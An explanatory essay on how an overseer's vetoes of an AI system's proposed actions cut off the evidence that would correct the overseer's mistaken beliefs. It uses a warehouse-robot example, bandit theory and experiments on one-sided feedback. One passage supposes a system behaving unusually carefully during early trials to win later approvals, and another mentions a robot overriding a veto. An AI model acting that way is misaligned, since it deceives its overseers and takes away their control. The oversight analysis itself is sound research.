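# How cautious overseers block the evidence that would correct their own false beliefs

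## What a veto does to the evidence

An AI system that acts in the world often works under an overseer, a person who can approve or veto the actions it proposes. A veto stops the action, so nobody observes how it would have turned out. Many of these systems also learn from their overseers. A reward learner is a system that infers what people want from their choices, corrections and vetoes, and picks its later actions accordingly.

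Vetoes prevent harm, but they also remove evidence. An overseer who wrongly believes that an action is dangerous will veto it, which prevents the event that would most directly have shown the belief to be wrong. Even an overseer who is attentive, honest and good at arithmetic can therefore stay mistaken for as long as they hold the job.

### A shelf in a warehouse

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that proposes to fetch an item from the top shelf of a loaded rack with a fast, long-reach grasp. The floor operator who supervises it has no background in robotics and cannot read its sensors. Either the shelf is sound or one of its brackets is about to give way. The operator sees only what follows a retrieval, such as an alarm, a blocked aisle or a shorter cycle time. Each outcome has a probability under either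 condition and a value to the operator:

| What the operator sees | Probability if hazardous | Probability if sound | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples, aisle blocked | 0.70 | 0 | −1000 |
| Item dropped, minor spill | 0.20 | 0 | −700 |
| Normal pick, instability later | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Pick 30% faster, no incident | 0 | 0.80 | +500 |
| Faster pick, minor misalignment | 0 | 0.15 | +200 |

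The expected value of a retrieval is −840 from a hazardous shelf and +430 from a sound one. A vetoed retrieval is worth 0.

The operator does not know the condition of the shelf, and so holds a belief about it: a probability, which changes as outcomes come in. Call the probability of a hazard p. The expected value of approving is then

430 × (1 − p) − 840 × p = 430 − 1270p

which is positive as long as p is below 430/1270, or about 0.34. A myopic overseer, one who chooses by the expected result of the next action alone and ignores what it would teach, approves below that threshold and vetoes above it. (The threshold would be higher if stopping the robot cost the operator something. In this example it costs nothing.)

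Tong's operator estimates the hazard at 0.30. The expected value is +49, so the operator trusts the robot, but the bracket turns out to be faulty. The paper is about this error of an overseer trusting too much.

In the opposite error, the shelf is sound but the operator puts the hazard at 0.40. Tong does not work through this case, but with the same payoffs the expected value is 430 − 1270 × 0.40 = −78, so the operator vetoes. In Tong's model, "no observation is drawn" in a round when the overseer shuts an action off, so the operator begins the next round still believing 0.40 and vetoes again. Each veto forgoes 430. After ten rounds the warehouse has forgone 4,300, and the operator's estimate is still 0.40.

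Very little evidence would have been needed to correct the mistake. A faster pick, with or without a misalignment, never happens on a hazardous shelf but happens 95% of the time on a sound one. A single approved run on a sound shelf would therefore have a 95% chance of taking the operator's belief that the shelf is hazardous from 0.40 to zero. In the other 5% of cases, the operator would see a normal pick followed by some instability, which is twice as likely on a hazardous shelf, and the belief would rise to 0.57. Real outcomes are less clear-cut than a table with zero probabilities, so a real operator might need several runs. Such a run would be an exploratory action, one with an uncertain result that people try partly to learn from it. By the operator's own estimate it has an expected loss of 78, and a myopic overseer doesn't consider whether the information would be worth that loss.

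The trap depends on the operator having to approve every retrieval. Tong's interface is looser and follows Overman and Bayati's *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which the agent chooses between acting and asking, the human chooses between trusting and overseeing, and the human can stop an action only if the agent has asked. Under those rules, a robot whose sensors showed a sound shelf would go ahead without asking, and the operator would see a fast, clean pick. But a robot with faulty sensors would go ahead too, so this is a weak argument for the looser rules. The problem is that a veto over every action, which gives the most protection, also lets the least evidence through.

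### Feedback from one side only

The operator sees outcomes for approved actions but never for vetoed ones. Learning theorists study this one-sided feedback as "apple tasting", named after a sorter who can find out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), a learner that predicts 0 for an item receives no feedback on that item.

Researchers who work with records of human decisions call the same structure selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of a bail judge who has every defendant's criminal history but learns about reoffending only for the defendants who go free. The paper also constructs a small case in which a decision-maker ignores the missing outcomes. The model accepts only one type of applicant, every accepted applicant turns out well, and retraining on the accepted applicants alone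 drives the model's parameter to the highest value allowed.

Therapists see the same pattern in anxious patients. Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues (2018), in *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies*, point out that people who avoid a situation they believe to be risky will struggle to find evidence against the belief, even if the situation has since become safe. The warehouse calculation leaves out the possibility that the operator was right last month, before a mechanic replaced the bracket. Moutoussis and colleagues also argue that avoidance can slow the correction of a belief but cannot by itself strengthen it, which fits an operator who stays at 0.40 rather than drifting up to 0.90.

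One of their patients avoided coffee shops because she expected people there to be well dressed and to mock her looks. She stood out of sight outside one for an hour and noted what the customers wore. Most were dressed casually, and she said this gave her the courage to start going in. A veto likewise removes only the evidence that the action itself would have produced, so somebody could still climb a ladder and look at the bracket.

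### Accidents and silence

False confidence does not last in the same way. If the bracket is failing but the operator puts the probability of that at 0.30, the first retrieval topples the stack or drops the item 90% of the time, and neither can happen on a sound shelf. Even the remaining outcome, a normal pick with later instability, raises the operator's belief from 0.30 to 0.46, past the threshold, so on these numbers the error lasts exactly one round. That round costs 840 on average. Two rounds of needless vetoes cost 860, and the operator learns nothing from them.

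Tong proves more generally that if the hazard changes the odds of what the overconfident operator sees, the expected number of runs before the operator's belief crosses the threshold is finite. A credible warning can reduce that number. But the result depends on the runs taking place, and they don't when an overseer vetoes them.

Approval is unusually informative in this example because the hazard appears nine times in ten. If a bad bracket toppled the stack only once in ten thousand retrievals, years of clean runs would look much the same with or without one, and the overconfident operator would learn very little until the accident.

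Normally nobody can count how often people intervene unnecessarily, because the intervention ends the run that would have shown whether it was needed. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using a robot arm that followed preset paths. The 60 participants, who thought the robot was learning from them, watched it place coloured shapes into matching holes and could take hold of the arm and redirect it whenever they chose. Because the paths were preset, the researchers knew for each trial whether the robot would have succeeded if left alone.

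When the script had the robot succeed in three quarters of its trials, participants corrected 9.8% of the runs that would have succeeded. When it succeeded in only a quarter, they corrected 2.0% of such runs. Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and step in at the first sign of a mistake. Only 30 people saw each kind of robot, their correction rates varied widely, and steering an arm is a milder act than a veto. Still, the results show that a competent system can draw needless interventions from people who are trying to help it. These interventions could be identified as needless only because the script determined which runs would succeed. In an ordinary workplace, they would have been recorded as robot errors caught in time.

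### Other reasons for the same veto

Some overseers veto a sound shelf because they dislike the harm more, rather than because they hold a false belief about risk. Suppose an operator values a toppled stack at −3000 instead of −1000. The average for a hazardous shelf falls to −2240, and the threshold drops to 430/2670, about 0.16. This operator vetoes at a belief of 0.20, which may be an accurate estimate. A clean run could change the operator's mind about the shelf, but no run could show that −3000 was the wrong value.

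Caution can also be justified. If four in ten racks that look like this one have a bad bracket, an operator who puts the chance of a bad bracket at 0.40 has judged the evidence well, even if this rack is sound. And some harms are bad enough that nobody should learn about them by trying. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) call an action catastrophic if the overseer deems it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. One of their examples is a car hitting pedestrians. They point out that a system that learns purely by trial and error will not avoid such an action until it has tried it, or something like it. In their experiments on three Atari video games, agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes per game. When a human blocked the dangerous moves at first, and a classifier trained on the human's decisions then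 took over, there were no catastrophes in two of the games.

An operator might veto a retrieval because they misjudge the shelf, because they dread a toppled stack, or because they are right to worry. The log is the same in all three cases. It contains the proposed retrieval and the veto but no outcome, so even the operator who is right gets no confirmation.

### Vetoes as lessons

The idea that a machine should learn from a person who stops it goes back to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the paper's model, a robot is unsure how much an action is worth to a human, and can propose the action and wait. A rational human stops the robot exactly when the action has negative value to her. The robot can therefore conclude from a switch-off that the action "must be bad", which gives it a reason not to disable the switch.

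This result is attractive, but it requires a human who knows what the action is worth. The operator at 0.40 doesn't know, and stops a retrieval worth +430. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for human error, but they model it as noise, where the human occasionally chooses wrongly, mostly when little is at stake. A false belief instead produces the same wrong choice every time, however much is at stake.

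The difference grows with repetition. If a learner starts out undecided about the retrieval and assumes that the overseer judges correctly nine times in ten, independently each time, it will put the odds that the retrieval is bad at 9 to 1 after one veto and 729 to 1 after three. Yet all three vetoes came from the overseer's single, unchanged belief that the shelf has a 0.40 chance of being unsound. The learner is now far surer of the harm than the overseer, who thinks the shelf is probably sound.

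The robot might also draw the wrong lesson about the operator. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, warn that a learner that treats systematic errors as random may wrongly conclude that a person does not want an option. If its sensors showed that the shelf was sound, the robot could make this mistake and decide that the operator has no interest in speed.

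Some systems are trained to copy the overseer's vetoes. In the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues, a human oversaw the agent for four and a half hours, and then a classifier called the Blocker, trained to imitate the human's blocks, took over permanently. Its training did not distinguish blocks that prevented harm from blocks that didn't, so it would have learned blocks based on a false belief just as well. In Pong, for example, the researchers declared the bottom of the screen a catastrophe zone, though it is harmless in the ordinary game, and the Blocker kept out every agent they tested.

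Coding agents now learn from refusals on a smaller scale. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that updates a classifier after each decision by the developer, and the classifier determines when the agent must check in. Three denials on one file push the classifier towards closer scrutiny, and the learned weights carry over to later sessions. Hedwig runs the project's tests on approved changes, whereas a denied change produces no evidence beyond the denial. Denials do make Hedwig ask more often, which gives the developer more chances to approve changes. But the evaluation measures how closely Hedwig follows the developer's preferences. A second model, given the rules of an invented cautious developer, marked four of eleven operations as needing a check-in, and Hedwig flagged all four. The score did not depend on whether those operations were risky.

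The same goes for the permission assistant in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which predicts whether a user would let an AI agent share a piece of personal data. It matches users' decisions 85.1% of the time. But the study behind it, with 205 participants, also found that people commonly permit too much or too little, so some of that accuracy presumably comes from reproducing their mistakes.

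A learner can also become more cautious than its overseer. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, note that an emergency stop shows that a behaviour is unacceptable but not what to do instead. They trained a simulated lander under a supervisor who stopped it whenever it descended too quickly near the ground. When trained only to avoid stops, the lander learned to keep away from the ground altogether. It did land when the training method also drew on its earlier policy. A warehouse robot trained only to avoid vetoes could likewise stop proposing fast retrievals. The operator would then have nothing left to veto, and anyone reading the log would find no sign that the two had ever disagreed about the shelf.

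## Why a reasonable overseer can stop learning for good

The operator who vetoed the sound shelf was myopic and ignored what a trial would teach. But statisticians and economists have studied this problem for decades and found that even an overseer who values information correctly can stop too early and never find out whether its belief was wrong.

Their model is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines, or arms, with unknown payout rates and learns about an arm only by playing it. Each play yields both a payout and information about that arm, but the arm that looks best now may not be the one most worth learning about. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) traces the problem to a 1933 paper by the Yale biostatistician W. R. Thompson.

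Oversight is a bandit problem in which one arm, the veto, gives the overseer no new information. A veto has a known reward of zero, while the reward from approval is unknown. Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, studied this kind of choice and proved that once the best policy picks the known arm, it should pick that arm again at the next step. Their result covers learners who discount the future at a constant rate and those who have a fixed number of equally important rounds left. With constant discounting, the overseer is in the same position after a veto as before it, like the warehouse operator stuck at 0.40. In this model, a sensible overseer who vetoes once will therefore keep vetoing.

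### A worked example

Suppose an approved action is worth +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. The overseer doesn't know the action's fixed success rate and starts out treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Statisticians write this belief as Beta(1,1). Each success adds one to the first number, and each failure adds one to the second. The expected success rate is the first number divided by the sum of the two. After two successes and one failure, the belief is Beta(3,2) and the expected rate is 60%.

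A myopic overseer approves an action as long as its expected payoff is at least zero, which means an expected success rate of at least one half. Starting from a Beta(1,1) prior, the overseer keeps approving until failures outnumber successes. Approvals then stop, so no further results arrive and the overseer has in effect banned the action.

Now let the true success rate be 70%, so that each approval is worth 0.4 on average and a ban is a mistake. Call the probability of a ban h. The first trial fails with probability 0.3, and the ban follows at once. Otherwise successes lead by one, and a ban requires the lead to fall by one and then by one again. Each of those falls has probability h, so

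h = 0.3 + 0.7h²

The equation has two solutions, 1 and 3/7. The smaller one applies because the lead tends to grow and may never fall back. The overseer therefore has a 3/7 chance, about 43%, of permanently banning an action that succeeds 70% of the time.

Seven in ten of these bans follow a failure on the first trial. After that failure, the overseer's belief is Beta(1,2), with an expected success rate of one third. The overseer still sees a one-in-four chance that the action succeeds more often than it fails, but that isn't enough for a myopic overseer to justify another try.

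If the true success rate is 30%, the overseer is certain to stop approving the action. The lead of successes over failures shrinks by an average of 0.4 per trial, so failures get ahead after an average of 1/0.4 = 2.5 trials. The overseer always discovers that a bad action is bad, but has only a 57% chance of continuing to approve a good one.

The starting belief matters a great deal:

| Starting belief | Lead in failures that ends approvals | Chance of a ban if the true rate is 70% | Average trials before a ban if the true rate is 30% |
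|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,2) | None needed | 100% | 0 |
| Beta(1,1) | 1 | 43% | 2.5 |
| Beta(4,1) | 4 | 3% | 10 |

An overseer who starts from Beta(4,1) acts as if they had started from Beta(1,1) and already seen three successes. They now give up only if failures get four ahead of successes. That takes four separate falls, each with probability 3/7, so they abandon a good action with probability (3/7)⁴, or about 3%. But they also run a bad action ten times on average, for a net loss of 4 instead of 1. At the other extreme, an overseer who starts with one imagined failure, at Beta(1,2), never tries the action.

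The records of banned actions look alike whether the actions are good or bad. An overseer that starts from Beta(1,1) bans an action when failures outnumber successes by exactly one, whether the log has one entry or fifty-one. An action that succeeds 30% of the time is 7/3 times as likely to produce any such log as one that succeeds 70% of the time. If the overseer reviewed equal numbers of both kinds, three in ten of the banned actions would be good, and rereading the logs would not show which.

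### What patience can and cannot fix

A more far-sighted overseer would accept a small expected loss now to make better decisions later. How large a loss it would accept depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a payoff in the next round counts relative to the same payoff now. All future rounds together count as much as nine present rounds if the discount factor is 0.9, and as much as ninety-nine if it is 0.99.

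Enough early failures will make such an overseer stop approving trials. Suppose the first n trials all fail, again starting from Beta(1,1). The expected success rate is then 1/(n + 2), and one more trial has an expected loss of n/(n + 2). At best, that trial would reveal the true success rate, and from then on the overseer could approve only if the rate was above one half. Averaged over the overseer's current belief, this knowledge would be worth 1/((n + 2) × 2ⁿ⁺¹) per round. The trial cannot be worth its expected loss once n × 2ⁿ⁺¹ is larger than the weight of the future.

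| Discount factor | Weight of the future, in rounds | Opening failures certain to end approvals | Chance of that run if the true rate is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 2 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4 | 0.8% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 7 | 0.02% |

The last column gives minimum values, since an overseer can also reach a ban in other ways. A more patient overseer is much less likely to impose a mistaken ban, but the risk remains at any discount factor below 1.

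Economists call this incomplete learning, which means settling permanently on a worse option because the better one no longer gets tried. The classic example comes from *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974), in which a seller doesn't know how much customers will pay. Rothschild showed that even if the seller chooses optimally among a finite set of prices, the seller may never learn which price is best.

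Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, recast Rothschild's problem with two prices and two customers who arrive one after the other. Both customers will pay the low price, and each will pay the full price of 1 with some probability that the seller doesn't know. The low price always produces a sale, so the seller learns nothing from it, and in this respect it works like a veto. If the seller treats every probability as equally likely, the full price earns 0.50 on average. By Loginova and Taylor's formula, the seller should then test the full price on the first customer only if the low price is below 5/9, or about 0.56. If the low price is 0.60, the best policy is to charge it both times, so the seller never learns the probability that a customer would pay full price, even if it is as high as 0.9.

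Easley and Kiefer (1988) extended Rothschild's finding to much more general sets of actions. In *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, Brezzi and Lai (2000) gave a simple proof that, in bandits with many arms, a learner who discounts the future and follows the optimal policy still has a positive probability of settling on an inferior arm.

The incompleteness of optimal learning depends on discounting. Jacko lists this result among the myths of the field because people repeat it without that condition. Kelly (1981) worked out what the best policy becomes as the discount factor approaches 1, for arms that either succeed or fail. In this limit, the learner plays the arm with the fewest failures so far and breaks ties in favour of the arm with more successes. The learner switches whenever the current arm has more failures than the other, so it keeps returning to both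 and eventually identifies the better one. With discounting, Kelly found that the learner begins by following this rule to gather information, gradually moves away from it, and ends by playing a single arm forever.

Kelly's rule doesn't apply exactly to oversight, because a veto never fails, but the reason for the difference still applies. If the future has unlimited weight, giving up a known payoff now can always be worthwhile. For a real overseer the future has limited weight, because racks get replaced, contracts end, and a loss this quarter matters more than a gain in ten years.

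An overseer who reasons well can therefore still impose a permanent ban. The optimal policy is the best one available given the overseer's starting belief and discount rate, even though it occasionally leads to a mistaken ban. Someone who wants fewer such bans has to argue that the starting belief was too pessimistic or the discount rate too high. The discount rate can easily be too high. For example, a shift supervisor who will move on in six months has little reason to accept losses now for knowledge that the warehouse would use for ten years.

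### A seller who gets stuck

Many decision-makers don't plan for learning at all. Jacko calculated how a range of rules perform in trials of 120 to 2,400 subjects, and myopic rules, which ignore the value of learning, did worse than almost all the others. They settled on one arm too early, and relatively often it was the worse one.

*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) examines how a seller can stop learning for good. The seller estimates demand, charges the price that looks best for the next customer, and updates the estimate after each sale or refusal. Companies commonly set prices in a similar way.

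The seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct. In the main example, the chance that a customer buys at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The best price is 0.78 if the first curve is right and 1.33 if the second is, and an unsure seller charges a price in between. At a price of 1, both curves give a 50% chance of a sale, so neither a sale nor a refusal is evidence for either curve. A seller who gives the second curve a probability of two thirds will charge exactly 1 and keep charging it.

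A seller is unlikely to start at exactly two thirds, but can drift there. Harrison and colleagues prove that when both curves are straight lines, the seller's belief can approach the sticking point but never cross it. If the second curve is correct, a seller who starts at 50% is certain to get stuck, because the truth lies on the far side of the sticking point. If the first curve is correct, their formula gives this seller a one-half chance of getting stuck. Overall, the seller fails to learn the truth three times out of four, and the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of customers.

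The result holds only if there is a price from which the seller learns nothing, some belief makes that price the most attractive, and the seller's belief cannot jump past that belief. In a second example, with S-shaped demand curves, a price of 0.95 is uninformative, but the most attractive price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's belief passes 54%, skipping 0.95. This seller is just as myopic but learns the truth quickly. After 500 simulated customers, the loss equaled the ideal profit from about 4 customers, compared with 27 in the straight-line example.

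Harrison and colleagues also offer two remedies. The seller can rule out prices close to 1, or can charge a fixed test price whenever the belief gets close to two thirds. Either one keeps the total expected loss below a fixed ceiling, however many customers arrive. With the best settings they tried, the test-price version lost the profit from 4.1 customers out of 2,000. When they set the test price to 1, which made the test uninformative, it lost the profit from between 113 and 144 customers. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, found the same kind of trap in a related problem, where a decision-maker treats the current estimate as if it were the truth.

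A veto is uninformative, like the price of 1, but it is worse for learning. The seller gathers some evidence while gradually approaching that price, whereas a veto cuts off the evidence in one step. The seller can also move from 1.00 to 1.10 at little cost, while the overseer may have no option between approving and vetoing unless somebody can devise a smaller or slower version of the action. Still, an overseer could adopt a version of the second remedy by agreeing in advance to consider a test whenever approvals stop on little evidence. The overseer has to decide whether to run the test, because a robot that ran it on its own initiative would be overriding the veto.

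### When many overseers fail together

Whether adding more overseers is a useful safeguard depends on what they know. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models a long queue of customers who each choose once between two products after reading all the earlier reviews. Each customer wants the better product, and none experiments to help later customers.

The chance that no customer in the queue chooses the better product does not shrink towards zero as the queue gets longer. If customers go by average ratings and the two products are close in quality, this chance is at least on the order of 1/√N, where N is the number of reviews each product starts with. Quadrupling the starting reviews only halves this bound. A similar bound holds for customers who are slightly or very pessimistic, even if they differ from one another.

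The proof combines two pieces of bad luck. The better product's opening reviews are poor, and the worse product's average never drops to the same level. Every customer then reads the same reviews and buys the worse product, so the better one gets no new reviews that could raise its average. An overseer can get stuck after the first piece of bad luck alone, because a veto always yields zero and its average can't drop.

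Suppose ten operators share one incident log, each starts from Beta(1,1), and the action succeeds 70% of the time. They behave like a single person, and there is a 43% chance that all ten end up banning the action. If each learned only from their own log, the chance of all ten banning it would be (3/7)¹⁰, or about 1 in 4,800, and on average between five and six would still be approving it. Each operator is equally likely to be wrong in either case, but sharing a log makes them all wrong at the same time, so nobody is left whose experience could correct the others.

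Banihashem and colleagues find that a small share of optimists can keep a group from failing. Suppose the example has an eleventh operator who reads the same log but started from Beta(4,1). The others may stop approving after an early failure, but the optimist keeps approving on their own shifts, and the others resume if the log recovers. The group now fails only if the optimist gives up, which has a 3% chance. The others' pessimism only slows the group down. Moderate optimism still leaves some risk. To remove it entirely, the degree of optimism has to grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of decisions.

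Optimists also lose more when the action really is bad. This one would have a net loss of 4 before stopping. That is tolerable for dropped parcels, but if a failure could bring a rack down on somebody, a single optimist on the rota would be a hazard however cautious the other ten operators were.

### Where real oversight differs

These theorems assume that evidence about an action comes only from trying it. Real overseers can also inspect equipment, call another site or read a test report, as the patient in the previous section did when she watched a coffee shop from outside. In the worked example, every ban from Beta(1,1) leaves the overseer exactly one success short of approving again. A single success at another warehouse would therefore be enough to restart approvals, provided that the overseer trusted the report and thought the two sites comparable. If one such report is available after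 a ban, the chance of a permanent ban falls from 43% to 18%.

Many of the theorems also treat the options as unrelated, so that trying one reveals nothing about another. Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis drop this assumption in *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*. In their model, every option's payoff depends on the same unknown quantity, though to different degrees, plus some noise. As long as every option depends on it at least a little, a learner following any policy eventually learns the quantity, and even a myopic learner settles on the best option.

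Mersereau and colleagues then add a "retirement option" whose payoff is known and doesn't depend on the shared unknown. With this option the guarantee disappears, and both the myopic learner and the optimal one may retire wrongly. An overseer who vetoes everything is in this position, but one who vetoes only the fast grasp can still learn from slow retrievals from the same shelf, because those also put weight on the bracket. A mistaken veto is most likely to last when the overseer no longer approves any action that could provide evidence against it.

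Conditions also change, whereas the worked example assumes a fixed success rate. An overseer who knows this should give old results less weight, but that doesn't always end a ban. If the overseer started out neutral, at Beta(1,1), the expected success rate climbs towards one half as the old failures lose weight, but never reaches it. If the overseer started out mildly favourable, at Beta(2,1), it reaches one half once the old results have lost half their weight. Past successes lose weight too, so the estimate of an overseer who rarely approves may drift up or down.

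The example also assumes that nobody manipulates the results. Loginova and Taylor focus mainly on a repeat customer who knows that the seller is learning. Such a customer sometimes refuses an acceptable price to keep later prices low, and the seller often does best to post prices that reveal nothing. A system whose future approvals depend on a few early trials could have a similar incentive to be unusually careful during them. Its clean results would then be weaker evidence than the example assumes.

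Whether a ban is correct also depends on the payoffs, as it did in the warehouse. If a failure had a payoff of −3 instead of −1, banning an action with a 70% success rate would be correct.

Finally, unlike real people, the overseer in the example gives every result the right weight. But people do show a similar asymmetry, known as the hot stove effect, in which their underestimates tend to last because they avoid whatever they have underestimated.

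## What experiments show about people who see results only when they say yes

The hot stove effect is named after Mark Twain's observation that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on one again, not even a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, used the idea to explain why people and organisations so often avoid risk and novelty. They argue that early bad luck is enough to cause this avoidance, even without any dislike of risk or novelty.

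Suppose someone who is indifferent to risk chooses repeatedly between a sure payoff of 0 and a gamble that wins or loses 1 with equal probability, so the two options are equally good on average. They start with the neutral Beta(1,1) belief from the worked example and drop the gamble once losses outnumber wins. The chance h of dropping it for good satisfies h = 0.5 + 0.5h², whose only solution is h = 1. This person therefore eventually settles on the sure payoff and appears risk-averse. A reward learner given only their choices could mistake the effect of a run of bad luck for a preference for avoiding risk.

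In *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), Denrell showed that a risk-neutral learner can end up preferring the sure thing even when following the best possible learning policy. Denrell and March also found that people take more risks if they learn slowly, imprecisely or forgetfully. An operator who forgets last year's accident, for example, will give sound racks another chance, but will also retry unsound ones.

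Most overseers don't ban an action outright and may approve it now and then, when the aisle is empty or the order is urgent. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias persists when a learner tries a disliked option less often instead of abandoning it. In Denrell's example, an option's payoffs vary around a true average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is above zero, but only once more if it is below. The learner's expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of such learners end up with a negative average.

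This happens because later payoffs dilute the early ones. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten more that average zero bring the overall average down to 1/6. If the first two average −1, a single further payoff of zero brings it up only to −2/3. The bias fades as samples grow, and it reverses if the learner samples more after a bad start than after a good one.

Updating beliefs correctly removes only part of the problem. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners, who give each result its proper weight, hold beliefs that are right on average. But if payoffs and starting beliefs follow normal distributions, more than half of these learners end up below that average, and a more optimistic minority balances them out. A panel of overseers who learn separately and then vote could therefore lean towards a veto even if every member reasons correctly.

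### Strangers in a trust game

The closest laboratory counterpart to a veto is a refusal to trust a stranger. *Why So Cynical?* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2010) describes an experiment in which participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each one with money. PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap* reports that there were 120 participants and 56 videos, and that each decision concerned €7.50, which grew to €30 if the participant handed it over. The stranger could then share the €30 or keep it.

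The researchers varied what participants learned afterwards. One group never found out what the strangers did. Another found out only about the strangers they had trusted, which is one-sided feedback. A third found out about every stranger, whether or not they had trusted them.

Participants guessed that 52% of the strangers would share, but 80% did. At 80%, handing over €7.50 brings back €12 on average. At 52% it brings back €7.80, so the offer looked barely worth taking to anyone who believed that figure. The group that always saw the outcome raised its estimate to 71% and handed over the money 70.1% of the time. The groups with one-sided feedback or no feedback did not correct their estimates. *Trust as a personal resource*, a later account by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, says that full feedback made the bias vanish, but the full-feedback group's estimate was still nine points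 too low.

One-sided feedback failed, which is surprising because these participants did trust some strangers and most strangers shared. They may have attributed the good results to their own skill at spotting honest people, and assumed that the people they had turned down would have kept the money. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) mentions experiments suggesting that people who get no feedback on a case remember it as though the outcome they expected had occurred.

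If overseers do this, the warehouse calculation understated the problem. It kept the operator's estimate at 0.40 after every veto, in line with the argument by Moutoussis and colleagues that avoidance alone cannot strengthen a belief. But an operator who remembers each veto as an accident averted would become more certain with each veto.

Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* describes a rival explanation for the cynicism, that people err on the side of underestimating strangers because misplaced trust does more harm than a missed opportunity. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because participants were already cynical when it began. The results show that full feedback can correct the belief, but not where the belief came from.

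Some of these findings should also apply to people who oversee machines. A log full of successful approvals may do little to change their view of the actions they veto. But if a robot's fast grasp fails because of a software fault, the next may fail for the same reason, so an overseer has better grounds to generalise from a single failure than a participant dealing with a series of strangers. A participant could also lose at most €7.50 on a stranger, while an operator may not know how bad an accident could be.

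Trust between people also has a social side that trust in machines lacks. Fetchenhauer and colleagues report that people avoid showing distrust, and suggest that someone who is trusted may feel obliged to honour that trust. An operator who vetoes a robot offends nobody, which probably makes vetoes easier, and trusting a bracket does not make it hold better.

The remedy is the hardest part of these experiments to apply to overseers. The researchers could tell participants what a rejected stranger had decided, because the stranger had already made the decision. When an overseer vetoes a retrieval, it never happens, so there is no outcome to show the overseer.

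### Rules that nobody tests

People don't always abandon an option as quickly as the theory suggests. Rich and Gureckis note that the hot stove effect has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory with a single uncertain option. In their own experiment, participants with one-sided feedback at first tried more options than those with full feedback, apparently because they wanted the information, but they began to go wrong when they generalised.

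The 101 online participants played beekeepers who could harvest honey from a cartoon bee or avoid it. A friendly bee earned them 2 cents, and a dangerous one cost them 10. The bees differed in four features, and those with a particular pair, such as spots and antennae, were dangerous. Someone who believes all spotted bees are dangerous and avoids them will never get stung, but will miss a third of the friendly bees and never see evidence against the belief.

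In a final test, participants who had received one-sided feedback chose correctly 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for those who had seen every outcome. The one-sided group also followed single-feature rules more closely. The difference in points between the groups was not statistically significant, partly because a few people with full feedback approached nearly everything and lost points.

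Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call such a stable false belief a learning trap. According to Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024), in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?*, about 20% of participants in the 2018 experiments found the correct rule, while about 45% settled on a single feature and were typically convinced that they had mastered the task. A warehouse operator could make the same mistake after a fast grasp topples a stack on the top shelf. If fast grasps are dangerous only on the top shelf, an operator who vetoes all of them will have no more accidents and will take the clean record as proof that the rule is right.

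Rich and Gureckis had used a computer model of learning to look for remedies. One was to give every bee its own distinctive features, so that people would treat it as an individual. Another was to hide some features at random, so that people couldn't rely on just one. Both helped the simulated learners, given enough practice. But in *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, Hayes, Young and colleagues report that neither remedy made the trap less common among people, nor did adding some randomness to the outcomes, and that some of these changes stopped people from learning any useful rule at all.

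Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention*, tested whether the order of early experiences matters. They used three features and gave about 75 people each combination of feedback and order. These are the shares who were following a single-feature rule at the end:

| Early experience | Saw every outcome | Saw outcomes only after approaching |
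|---|---|---|
| Random order | 5.3% | 21.3% |
| Dangerous bees before some safe kinds | 8% | 42.7% |
| Every safe kind before the dangerous bees | 3.7% | 28.9% |

An early loss roughly doubled how often people fell into the trap under one-sided feedback. Showing them all the safe kinds first did not prevent this, nor did a revised sequence with more dangerous bees. With full feedback, the trap was rare regardless of the order. The narrowing seems to begin with attention. Eye tracking in *The role of attentional processes* showed that people in the trap had come to look mostly at a single feature.

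Seeing a partner's choices has helped more. In two of the experiments by Budiono and colleagues, nobody in the trap escaped by continuing alone. When participants could watch a partner who chose correctly, but couldn't see the partner's results, a third escaped. In another experiment they could also read the partner's rule, and 80% escaped. Each figure comes from only 25 people, and the partner was a computer program.

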